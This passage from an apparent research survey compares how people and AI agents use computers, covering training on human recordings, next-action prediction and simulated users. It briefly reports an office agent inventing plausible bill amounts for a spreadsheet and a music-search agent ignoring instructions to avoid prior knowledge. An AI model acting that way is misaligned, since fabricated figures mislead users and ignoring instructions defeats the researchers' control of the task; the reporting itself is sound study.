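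In another test, FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco using arrow keys, after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data. At the start of fine-tuning, it predicted whether the driver would press left, right or no key with 50% accuracy. A model that always predicted "no key" would score the same if the driver pressed nothing half the time. However, a baseline model with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video started lower and improved more slowly, so something useful did carry over from the recordings. It may have been general knowledge of how key presses change a moving picture, which is not a specifically human habit.

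Standard Intelligence also had to guard against a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use. FDM-1's training recordings contain no delay between an action and its effect, but an agent that controls a remote computer has to wait for each new image. The company therefore put the model and the computers it controlled in the same cloud region and cut the delay from screen capture to action to 11 milliseconds, about a third of the time between frames.

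### What inferred labels leave out

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, also trained a labeller on human recordings (OpenCUA's logs) and used it to label 1.52 million steps in 39,000 YouTube tutorials. In a test on 23 hours of other recordings, the labeller detected 80% of scrolls, 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of individual key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen.

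The missing key presses affect how human-like a model's behaviour is. For example, if an experienced user alternates between menus and keyboard shortcuts but the labeller detects only the menu clicks, a model trained on its output will learn to use the mouse more than the user did. The filter that selects the videos may add to this bias, because it keeps only stretches in which the cursor is visible in at least 80% of frames, and some programs hide the cursor while someone types.

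Song and colleagues trained their labeller without any human demonstrations. A script visited web pages and performed about 600,000 random clicks, scrolls and other actions, recording the screen before and after each one. The labeller learned from these recordings how interfaces respond to actions, and the researchers then used it to infer what people had done in 53,125 tutorial videos. It got both the action and its details right 92% of the time, but that test used data from the same script. Lu and colleagues checked the action details their own labeller gave for unfamiliar YouTube tutorials and found about 66% of them plausible. The two tests are too different to show which labeller is better.

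The labeller in *Watch and Learn* can't recognise keyboard shortcuts. Song and colleagues point out that most shortcuts have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar, so an agent can still complete nearly all tasks without them. This is a good defence if the goal is a capable agent, but it doesn't help if the agent is meant to behave like the people in the videos. Their method also reduces actions that look identical on screen to the shortest sequence that explains the change, which removes some redundant actions.

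Accurate labels matter for performance. Song and colleagues labeled the same tutorials with their own method and with TongUI, an earlier method that uses an existing agent to identify the actions. They fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open GUI agent, separately on each set of labels and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Their own labels raised its success rate from 27.3% to 31.1%, while TongUI's lowered it to 23.8%.

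Tutorials are also an unusual sample of human behaviour. A presenter has often rehearsed the task, explains it to an audience and may edit out mistakes. An agent that copied a tutorial perfectly would behave like someone giving a lesson, hesitating less and making fewer mistakes than an ordinary user.

### Reasoning added by models

Many demonstration datasets include a sentence or more of reasoning before each action, but the demonstrators usually didn't write it. For *VideoAgentTrek*, GPT-5 wrote a short statement of intent for each action, such as scrolling to bring a button into view. It used the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of what the presenter said within a minute of it.

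GPT-5 thus had information about how each action turned out, which the person taking it did not. A click made out of habit or by accident may therefore appear in the data as a deliberate step. The added text also strongly influences training, because the loss counts every output token and a sentence of reasoning usually has more tokens than a click command. As a result, much of what the agent learns to imitate is GPT-5's way of explaining actions.

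Song and colleagues measured how much model-written reasoning helps when a model receives a few example trajectories in its prompt. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of OSWorld tasks both without examples and with examples that contained only screenshots. It completed 23.0% when the examples also included people's actions, and 24.3% when reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash was added as well. The last increase is only about five tasks, but two other models showed the same pattern. By this measure, adding the reasoning helped about as much as adding the actions.

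### How much of each dataset comes from people

MolmoWeb mixes human and synthetic demonstrations. Most of its synthetic trajectories come from a Gemini model that reads the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page's elements, instead of viewing the page as a person does. The model chooses an element by its number, and software converts this choice into a click at a position on the screenshot. Other trajectories come from several models that together plan, act and check the results, or from a script that follows links through a map of a website. A language model then writes a goal to fit the script's route.

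Human demonstrations make up 23% of the examples in MolmoWeb's training mix, and synthetic demonstrations make up 57%. The remaining 20% teach the model to read screenshots and locate elements. Counting trajectories overstates the human share. People produced 152,000 of about 278,500 trajectories, more than half, but 116,000 of those 152,000 are short segments cut from longer human recordings.

| Dataset | Who performed the tasks | How the actions were obtained | Who wrote the reasoning |
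|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | People | Logged directly | A model |
| FDM-1 | People | Inferred, after training on contractor recordings | None before actions |
| *VideoAgentTrek* videos | People, mostly in tutorials | Inferred, after training on human logs | GPT-5 |
| *Watch and Learn* videos | People in tutorials | Inferred, after training on random scripted actions | Gemini, for examples in prompts only |
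| MolmoWeb | People, models and scripts | Logged or generated | Models |

Small irregularities that look human may not come from recordings of people. To teach MolmoWeb where to click, Gupta and colleagues generated more than seven million examples from web pages. They placed each click at a random point near the centre of the element, so that the model wouldn't always click the exact middle. If MolmoWeb's clicks are scattered around the centres of buttons, as a person's would be, the scatter may come from these randomly placed clicks.

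### Human against synthetic demonstrations

Gupta and colleagues also compared human and synthetic demonstrations as training data for agents. They trained one model on 28,000 human trajectories and another on 106,000 synthetic ones. The model trained on human data had a success rate of 27.8% on WebVoyager, and the one trained on synthetic data had 67.8%. Training on both gave 68.5%, so the human demonstrations added very little. On Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark of live websites, adding them lowered the score slightly, from 22.0% to 21.4%.

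That comparison favours synthetic data because there was almost four times as much of it. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from the Gemini agent, using the same task instructions.

| Benchmark | Trained on human trajectories | Trained on synthetic trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| DeepShop (online shopping) | 19.8% | 24.4% |

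Training on the synthetic demonstrations gave higher scores on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence about these particular collections, but it doesn't show that human demonstrations are worse in general. The reasoning attached to the human recordings was written afterwards, and Gupta and colleagues list its different style and quality as a possible reason for the weak results in the larger experiment. The model trained on 2,700 human trajectories did better on WebVoyager than the one trained on 28,000, so the two experiments must differ in more than the number of trajectories.

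Gupta and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the human demonstrations were worse for training. People explore unfamiliar websites and take detours, which makes their trajectories longer and harder to learn from. The Gemini agent can also read information in the accessibility tree that isn't obvious from the screenshot, so it may take a more direct route.

In the larger experiment, the human recordings include scrolling inside a particular part of a page, such as a list with its own scroll bar, while the synthetic ones only scroll the whole page. A model trained on human data alone scrolled in both ways. After training on the two kinds of data together, it almost always scrolled the whole page, even when it needed to scroll only one part. Gupta and colleagues don't give frequencies, but the change suggests that synthetic demonstrations can displace a human habit the model would otherwise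 have learned.

### Learning from video without action labels

Induction Labs pretrained its model Photon-1 without labelled data. The model learned to predict a compressed form of the next frame in screen recordings, using 575 million frames sampled once per second, or about 18 years of video. Anticipating what the user will do helps the model predict the next frame, so it can learn about people's behaviour without a record of their clicks. Induction Labs then fine-tuned the model on fewer than 35,000 trajectories to teach it the format of instructions and actions, and afterwards applied reinforcement learning.

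This approach avoids the bias of a labeller that misses key presses, because any visible effect of a key press remains in the video. But at one frame per second, the video loses most of the detail of the cursor's movement.

Induction Labs reports that Photon-1 acquired human habits from the video. After reinforcement learning, the model used a copy of ChatGPT on its virtual computer to draft text and answer questions. This habit may well come from the recordings, but a model rewarded for finishing tasks could also learn to use a chatbot because it helps. Running the same reinforcement learning on a model without the video pretraining would help separate the two explanations.

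### What success rates reveal about human-likeness

Almost all the results for these systems are success rates, which don't show the steps an agent took. Lu and colleagues, for example, raised a small model's success rate on OSWorld from 9.3% to 15.8% by training it on tutorial videos before the usual human demonstrations. With half the video data, it reached 13.3%. The video training also gave the model more practice at reading screens and many explanations written by GPT-5, so the gain can't be attributed to people's habits alone.

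Their other benchmark, AgentNetBench, comes closer to measuring similarity to people. It checks whether the model chooses an acceptable action at each step of 100 tasks from AgentNet. Video training raised the score from 64.1% to 69.3%. However, there is often more than one correct way to proceed, so the benchmark accepts several actions at many steps. A model could therefore score well by consistently choosing an option that few people take.

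The 2,700 pairs of human and synthetic trajectories would allow a better test. Researchers could give the model trained on each set new tasks that people had also done, then compare how far its routes were from the human ones with how far people's routes were from each other. The model trained on human recordings might fail more often yet behave more like a person. Studies that fine-tune models on shoppers' clicks score them against what each shopper did next, but the evaluations of these general-purpose agents don't score them against people's actions.

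### How later training dilutes the human share

Keeping only successful demonstrations changes the mix of behaviour in the data. Suppose 60% of people look for a product by browsing categories and succeed 60% of the time, while the other 40% use the search box and succeed 90% of the time. If developers keep only the successful attempts, each method makes up half of the data. An agent trained to imitate these data will use the search box more often than people do, even though every demonstration came from a person. Gupta and colleagues filtered their model-generated trajectories this way and had workers correct or redo human recordings that failed review.

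Reinforcement learning goes further, because its objective doesn't refer to the demonstrators at all. It maximises the average reward over the agent's own attempts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory the agent produces and $R(\tau)$ is its reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the shopping example, an agent that matches people's choices succeeds 72% of the time, and one that always searches succeeds 90% of the time, so training favours always searching. The agent still uses a method it learned from people, but more often than they did. With more practice, it may also find methods that no demonstrator used.

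A stage of training can also use no human data. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes an experiment at Induction Labs in which a model explored a computer terminal by itself. The company then used that experience to train a model to predict how the terminal responds, with no human-supervised data at that stage. The trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate terminal benchmark. The exploring model chose its own commands, but people had designed the terminal that responded to them.

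## Predicting what a particular user does next

Researchers can test whether a model can predict a given person's behaviour by showing it the current page and the earlier steps from a recording of that person using a website, then asking what the person did next. After each answer, right or wrong, the recording advances through the person's real action and the model predicts the following one. A wrong answer therefore never takes the model to a page the person didn't visit, which makes the test easier than imitating someone over a whole task. But the scoring is stricter than in most agent benchmarks, because an action that would have completed the task still counts as wrong if the person did something else.

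### Shopping sessions on Amazon

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to data collection. The sessions contain 230,965 actions, or about seven each. Every session starts with a search and ends when the shopper either clicks to buy (4,432 sessions) or closes the window (27,433 sessions).

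The model reads a simplified version of the page's code, in which each link, button and text box has a descriptive name. It can click a named element, type and submit text, or end the session. A prediction counts only if the type of action, the element and any typed text all match what the shopper did, so a search for "running shoes" is wrong if the shopper typed "running shoes men".

The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86% of actions, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 11.69%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so their scores are a poor guide to how well prompting works today.

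Comparing the same small models before and after fine-tuning on shoppers' actions is more informative. Click logs don't record why people act, so in one version of the training data Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reason for each action, using recordings of shoppers thinking aloud as examples.

| Model | Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned on actions | Fine-tuned on actions and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
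| Qwen2.5-7B | Next action | 4.25% | 16.67% | 17.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Purchase F1 | 11.94% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | Next action | 4.25% | 14.17% | 15.84% |
| Mistral-7B | Purchase F1 | 11.27% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Next action | 2.93% | 9.31% | 15.77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Purchase F1 | 8.60% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

The purchase score covers only the last action of each session, where the model has to predict whether the shopper buys or leaves. It combines precision $P$, the share of predicted purchases that really happened, with recall $R$, the share of real purchases the model predicted:

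$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

DeepSeek-R1 again did best among the prompted models, with an F1 score of 20.01%. Purchases end 13.9% of all sessions. If the test sessions have the same mix, always predicting a purchase would score higher, at 24%, with a precision of 0.139 and a recall of 1. Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat this baseline only after training with the written reasons.

### What the gain from fine-tuning shows

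Fine-tuning on the clicks almost quadrupled Qwen's accuracy, so the logs contain information about shoppers that the model lacked or could not use when it was only prompted. Some of that information is about human habits. People searched an average of 2.82 times per session, over seven times as often as they applied a filter. The prompted models instead tended to keep the first search, filter the results and buy something. When one shopper typed "tee conector", the fine-tuned Qwen correctly predicted a second search with the spelling corrected, while Claude predicted a click on a product. The prompted models also often kept shopping or bought something when the shopper had closed the window.

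Lu and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from building and testing models to complete tasks. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. All the prompted models had been through post-training, and Psych-201 showed that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's typed responses. Testing a prompted base model would help show whether the habits were missing after pretraining or lost later.

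Part of the gain may also have little to do with habits. A model trained on Amazon sessions learns how Amazon's pages work and that most sessions end without a purchase. The test sessions were new to the model, but the study doesn't report whether the shoppers were. Shoppers averaged nine sessions each, so the training data may include a test shopper's earlier searches for the same thing.

The study also didn't measure how predictable the shoppers were, so there is no limit to judge the 17% against. The best accuracy any predictor can reach is the average probability of the most likely action:

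$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_a p^*(a \mid c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is everything the model sees, and $p^*(a \mid c)$ is the share of shoppers in that situation who take action $a$. If clicks on a page of results are spread over 20 products and the most popular one gets 15% of them, no model can exceed 15% accuracy on that page. Shoppers also see product photographs and the page layout, which the simplified code leaves out, so a model with screenshots might do better.

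### Knowing who the shopper is

The Amazon models learned what shoppers in general do. *OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether knowing about an individual shopper helps predict what they do next, using 692 sessions from 51 people who shopped on Amazon with a browser extension installed. Participants filled in a survey about their background, shopping preferences and personality, and some gave an interview. The extension occasionally asked them why they had just done something, which produced 604 explanations in their own words.

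Two thirds of the recorded actions were scrolls. The researchers removed these, along with very short sessions and actions on rarely visited pages, before testing four prompted models on sessions from 15 of the shoppers. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 21.5% of actions with the shopper's profile and 22.1% without it. The profile didn't reliably help the other models either, though it often improved their guesses about the type of action. Shoppers left without buying at 40 of the 902 tested steps. GPT-4.1 predicted leaving 29 times and DeepSeek-R1 five times, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never did.

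In *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on the shoppers' actions also helped, raising a version of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.32% to 35.14%, well above the much larger GPT-4.1. The Amazon study also reports 35.14% on these data, so this is probably one experiment reported twice rather than a replication.

Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for predicting exactly what the shopper did rather than for completing a task. This raised the score to 39.58%, so the highest possible score for these sessions, given the same information, must be at least about 40%.

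Reinforcement learning without the earlier fine-tuning reached only 24.72%, and that model never predicted that a shopper would leave, because the reward favoured guessing clicks. A correct prediction of leaving earned 1 point, while correct predictions of most kinds of click earned 1,000, to stop the model from concentrating on easy actions. Guessing a click with a 1% chance of being right therefore earned 10 points on average, ten times as much as correctly predicting an exit. The model that was fine-tuned first was trained with almost the same reward but still predicted exits, because it had already learned from the logs that people sometimes leave. So a reward for matching people can produce behaviour unlike theirs if it gives far more points for some matches than for others.

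After both stages of training, the model used the profiles. Giving it another shopper's profile cut its accuracy from 39.58% to 28.94%. Removing the profile lowered accuracy only to 37.80%, but the score for predicting whether the session ended in a purchase fell from 79.45% to 59.73%. The profile thus seems to help more with predicting whether someone will buy than where they will click next. It may also work partly by identifying the shopper. If the training data included other sessions by the same person, the model could match the profile to that person's past behaviour without learning how price-conscious or impatient people behave in general.

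### Learning one person's habits from their phone

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of activity than shopping and describes each person in more detail than a survey. It uses data from a month of ordinary phone use by 20 people, 1.9 million screenshots in total. A vision-language model turned these into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering around 15 seconds. The prediction task was to read 16 consecutive descriptions, with the screenshots, and write the next eight.

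The LongNAP system first writes a guess about what the user is doing and uses it to search notes from earlier in the month. If the user has just received reviews of a research paper, the search might return a note that this person puts off writing and divides work among co-authors on Slack. LongNAP then revises its guess, predicts the user's next actions and stores its new reasoning for later searches. A separate model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the user did. This score is the reward for reinforcement learning.

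The researchers trained one model per person on two weeks of data, used the third week to tune it and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, against 0.27 for a prompted Gemini 3.0 Flash with access to past actions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model LongNAP is built on, only from 0.18 to 0.21. Fine-tuning helped much more with shopping, perhaps because shoppers choose from a small set of actions on similar pages, whereas the phone data cover activities as different as games and banking.

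Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which Shaikh and colleagues consider a predicted sequence mostly right. This rose to 25.9% in the tenth of cases where its repeated predictions agreed most closely. LongNAP may have learned to suit Gemini's scoring, since Gemini provided both the reward in training and the score in the test. However, two of the researchers compared predictions themselves, and they preferred those from LongNAP 79% of the time.

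Some people were much more predictable than others. One participant used the phone almost exclusively to fill in surveys, and for that person even plain fine-tuning scored 0.40. A single model trained on ten people and tested on five others beat the prompted Gemini by 13%, compared with 39% for the personal models. Much of what LongNAP learns therefore seems to be specific to the individual rather than true of phone users in general.

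### Predicting crowds of shoppers

A simulator that is wrong about individuals can still be right about the average, which is often all a company needs. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Shopify, which hosts online shops. SimGym sends simulated shoppers to versions of a shop with the old and new visual themes to estimate how the change affects the share of visitors who put something in their cart.

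SimGym puts human data into the model's prompts instead of fine-tuning on it. For each shop, it sorts real sessions into five groups by features such as length, number of searches and money spent. A language model then writes shopping goals and profiles for each group, covering traits such as price sensitivity and how thoroughly people browse. The share of simulated shoppers told they are ready to buy follows the group's real add-to-cart rate.

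With 600 simulated shoppers per shop, SimGym correctly predicted the direction of the change in 69% of cases across 20 shops, and the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.64. With profiles borrowed from similar shops, accuracy fell to 62% and the correlation to 0.27. With goals but no profiles, accuracy was 52%, close to chance. Removing the shoppers' memory of their own session lowered accuracy to 55%, because nearly half of the shoppers without memory got stuck repeating actions.

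Twenty shops is a small sample, and random guessing would get the direction right in 14 or more of them about 6% of the time. The simulation is also noisy. When Castelo and colleagues compared two runs with the same setup and up to 700 shoppers each, the runs agreed on the direction in only about 73% of shops. That is just above SimGym's rate of agreement with real customers, so a less noisy version might do better. The researchers had selected shops with a measurable change in customer behaviour, so the results don't show how often SimGym would predict a change where there was none.

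### A simulated user built from modules

COGENT, the simulator by Chi and colleagues, tries to make a model act more like a person by dividing its decisions into steps based on theories of human cognition. It uses GPT-5.4 without any further training on human data. One cycle, from screenshot to mouse click, runs as follows:

1. Perception picks out the parts of the screen the simulated user notices and masks the rest.
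2. Retrieval looks up relevant facts and procedures in the user's memory, such as what an icon means.
3. Comprehension combines these into an interpretation of the situation, including whether the last action worked.
4. Control judges whether the task is finished, updates states such as frustration, and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up.
5. Action reasoning lists possible actions, drawn from remembered procedures, visible controls and exploratory guesses, and chooses one.
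6. Execution finds the chosen target on the original screenshot and performs the click or keystroke.

Each step receives only what earlier steps pass on, so the simulated user can't choose a button it hasn't noticed. Researchers can change one part and observe the effect. In one demonstration, the agent closed a window by clicking the close button, but used Alt+F4 after the researchers added that shortcut to its memory. In another, an agent with low initial frustration tried again when a report failed to open, while one with high initial frustration asked for help.

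Chi and colleagues tested COGENT on 1,208 recorded human actions from AgentNetBench. It predicted 59.8% exactly, against 53.7% for a GPT-5.4 agent told to act as a user and 52.2% for one without that instruction. These figures are far above those for shopping, but the agents were given the person's goal, and a desktop task such as changing a setting leaves less choice than browsing for a gift.

In the second comparison, the agents carried out 43 Windows tasks from A11y-CUA, a dataset that includes recordings of people doing the same tasks. COGENT's average sequence distance from people was 0.511, compared with 0.612 for the agent told to act as a user. The distance between two people was 0.344. COGENT also succeeded on slightly more tasks, 24 compared with 19.

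It is doubtful that the cognitive modules explain COGENT's performance. COGENT calls GPT-5.4 several times per action, so the researchers also tested an agent without cognitive modules that makes five proposals and takes a majority vote. Its distance of 0.532 was not reliably different from COGENT's. Relative to how much people differed from each other on each task, this agent was slightly closer to them than COGENT was (a ratio of 1.89 against 2.02), though this difference could also be chance. COGENT was clearly closer to people only in how often it used each type of action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing.

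Tests in which the researchers altered one module at a time support the same conclusion. Neither giving the later steps access to the whole screen nor clearing COGENT's working memory before each cycle reliably changed how well it predicted people's actions on AgentNetBench. Removing the check on whether the last action had worked lowered exact agreement from 57.3% to 53.6%, and almost half of the lost matches concerned when to stop. However, these tests started with no stored knowledge or personality, so they provide little evidence about what those parts could add.

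COGENT's simulated feelings were only partly realistic. The researchers compared them with reports from 42 people on seven states, including effort, frustration and time pressure. The states most strongly correlated in people also tended to be the most strongly correlated in COGENT. But people under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while COGENT showed only a slight, unreliable tendency to switch more.

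### Simulated customers in conversation

Developers also use models to play the user, so that they can test an assistant without recruiting people. In τ-bench, a common test of this kind, a simulated customer asks an airline or shop agent to change a booking or return an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

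The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which were more cooperative. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they complained less when something went wrong.

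Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent. This fits the evidence, although they didn't vary these habits one at a time to see which ones raised the success rate. The human customers were also crowd workers playing a written role, with no flight or refund of their own at stake, so some of the agent's failures may come from people misreading their instructions.

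The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, which averages four aspects of conversation, the pattern of successes and failures, and the ratings given afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, so ordinary variation between people does not fully explain the gap. Describing the human habits in a simulator's prompt, in an attempt to correct it, moved some features closer to people but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

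Simulators are often also used to rate the agent after the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the rating scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Part of this difference may arise because the human raters had just used the agent themselves, while GPT-5.1 rated conversations it had not taken part in. Ratings from people who had only read the transcripts would separate the effect of taking part from the effect of using a model as the rater.

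The benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, didn't match people's views either. People thought that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

### Training simulators on real users' messages

If the problem with simulated users is that they write like assistants, training them on real users' messages should help. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by measuring how useful simulators are for training assistants. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and also prompted the original model to play a user. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies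 of one small assistant, each against a different simulator, and asked 283 people to compare the trained assistants.

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. That training therefore made no detectable difference to people, even though the assistant had learned to score better with its simulated user.

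On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant in 68.4% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did so in 55.4%. Starting the role-play from a real user's first message raised that figure to 59.9%, and giving the simulated users traits such as impatience brought it to 61.3%. The advantage of real data was largest in creative writing and editing, where the user's reactions shape the result, and there was no reliable difference in mathematics or coding.

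Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from real users. With fine-tuned simulators, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%, while larger role-playing models brought little or no gain. This suggests that the role-playing models were limited by how they had learned to write, not by a lack of ability. This fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models assign low probability to text that people write.

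However, training on real messages does not guarantee a realistic simulated user. UserLM-8B, whose training method Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 on the τ-bench similarity index, below many prompted models. It put nearly twice as many identifying details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of such specialised models to difficulty following complex role instructions. WildChat's users brought their own questions to a chatbot, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep to an assigned story with the right order numbers. UserLM-8B is also smaller than the simulator in the main WildChat experiment, which measured the quality of the resulting assistant rather than the simulator's similarity to people. Running the WildChat simulators of different sizes on τ-bench would show how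 much of the problem comes from model size and how much from the change of setting.

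## Same tasks, different routes, tools and mouse movements

Several studies have given people and agents the same tasks to compare their complete routes. This comparison is possible because an agent that does a whole task by itself, unlike a model in a next-click test, sees only the screens its own actions lead to.

### Searching for music

Movin and colleagues ran their comparison in the Spotify app. Thirty-nine people used their own phones and accounts, and each was assigned four of ten search tasks. One task was to find the composer of the music for a Netflix series about chess and play the first track of that composer's newest album. The agent combined GPT-5 with AppAgent, a program that lets a model operate phone apps. It attempted every task five times with test accounts.

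The agent succeeded in 56.4% of the runs that counted, and people succeeded in 53.3% of their attempts. The agent took a median of 11 actions, compared with 18 for people. The wording of its first search was about as similar to a person's as two people's were to each other, with average similarities of 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. First searches from two runs of the agent were more alike, at 0.75.

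The routes differed more. From a search screen, the agent searched again 48% of the time. From a playlist, it went to an artist's page 83% of the time, while people did so 32% of the time and started playing something 50% of the time. From a podcast's page, the agent returned to search 76% of the time, while people did so 27% of the time and opened an episode 67% of the time.

Movin and colleagues compared the agent's most frequent moves between screens with those of the participants. Averaged over tasks, the overlap was 0.44 for the top ten moves and 0.29 for the top twenty, which corresponds to about six shared moves out of ten and nine out of twenty. The agent and the participants therefore agreed on the main paths but much less on the rarer ones.

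Some of this decline would occur even if the agent behaved exactly like a person. The agent had at most five usable runs per task, so many of the moves in its top twenty may have happened only once or twice. The study doesn't report the overlap between two groups of participants, which would show how much of the decline comes from small samples. Pooling all the tasks gave more data, and the overlap was then 0.54 for both the top ten and the top twenty.

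### When the model already knows the answer

GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten tasks without opening the app. Movin and colleagues had screened their participants and did not rely on tasks whose answers people already knew, so for a fair comparison the agent had to look things up too. The researchers told the agent that it knew nothing about music, films or history and had to find everything in the app.

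The agent didn't always comply. In one run of a task to find a New York Times podcast about pop music, it immediately searched for "popcast", the podcast's name. The researchers read all 50 runs and removed 11 that used such shortcuts. Eight of these came from two tasks, which the researchers left out of the comparison of searches and the task-by-task comparison of routes. With the shortcut runs included, the agent's success rate would have been 62.0%.

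Reading the logs can catch a search that shows the model already knew something relevant, but not a case where it recognises the right artist in a list and leaves no sign of having done so. Recognising the artist would lead it to open fewer wrong pages, which may partly explain why the agent explored less than people did. Comparing the agent's routes on the three tasks it couldn't answer in advance with its routes on the others would help test this.

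The instructions may also have affected the routes. They told the agent to search for a song first to find out who wrote it, and to look up each item separately. An agent that follows these instructions will search a lot, whatever habits it learned in training. The result is therefore good evidence that similar success and similar searches can occur with different routes, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 naturally prefers searching to browsing.

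### Office work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used longer tasks and allowed a wider choice of tools. The 16 tasks included analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo or a company's web page. For each task, the researchers hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any software they liked. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 48 human and 64 agent trajectories.

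The raw recordings were hard to compare. Human recordings averaged 981 actions and agent recordings 34, partly because a person types a phrase at a time while an agent can write an entire file in one action. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each recording into steps. They first split it wherever the screen changed substantially, such as at a switch from a browser to a code editor. A language model then merged neighbouring segments that served the same purpose and gave each step a short description, such as "apply formatting to data sheet". A model also matched the steps between pairs of recordings, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

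At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. People who worked without AI tools shared 84.0% with each other, so by this measure the agents were about as similar to people as people were to one another. The steps are very broad, though, and anyone who has to analyse data and present the results will clean the data, analyse them and make slides.

The agents carried out these steps mostly with code, at a rate of 93.8%, even for slides and graphic design, while people worked in Excel, PowerPoint, Figma and similar software. When Wang and colleagues compared the steps at the next level of detail, the agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also used code, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

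The 7.1% is hard to interpret without a similar figure for pairs of people. Two people probably share few detailed steps if one cleans a table in Excel and the other does it in Python. People's choice of tools could also change their broad steps. Those who let AI tools do an entire task shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who worked without AI, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so recordings of people at work no longer show purely human habits.

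### Why the agents wrote programs

One explanation is that the models learned from code. Most text about office software leaves out the clicks, but a program contains every step it carries out. A model trained on text can therefore learn how programmers work in much more detail than how PowerPoint users work. In that case, the agents did inherit a human way of working, but they inherited it from programmers, who are a minority of computer users.

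Wang and colleagues find the tendency understandable in fields such as engineering, which are well represented in the code models learn from, and more notable in visual work. But a model that has learned to write code can also use it to draw a logo or generate slides, so training on code could explain the tendency in visual work too. The researchers also cite work suggesting that models may be better at editing symbols than at adjusting pixels.

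The available tools are another possible cause. All four agents could run commands as well as click, and OpenHands was built mainly for coding. To make the same company web page, ChatGPT Agent used an internal image generator, Manus used a specially designed program, and OpenHands wrote HTML or drew an image with Python, depending on the model. Because developers supplied some of these tools, the differences can't come from human data alone.

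Programs may also be more efficient. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. Reinforcement learning would favour programs if they helped agents finish more tasks. But the agents may have written programs for some other reason and been faster as a result. Their success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet.

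The study didn't vary these causes separately. Giving the same model the same tasks with and without a command line would show how much the tools matter. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, would show whether training for success strengthened the preference.

### Everyday tasks in Windows

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compares people with agents that had no special programming tools. The researchers recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as moving a file, making a chart or adding a frying pan to an online shopping cart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, did the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard. The table shows averages per task, with the success rate and time for comparison.

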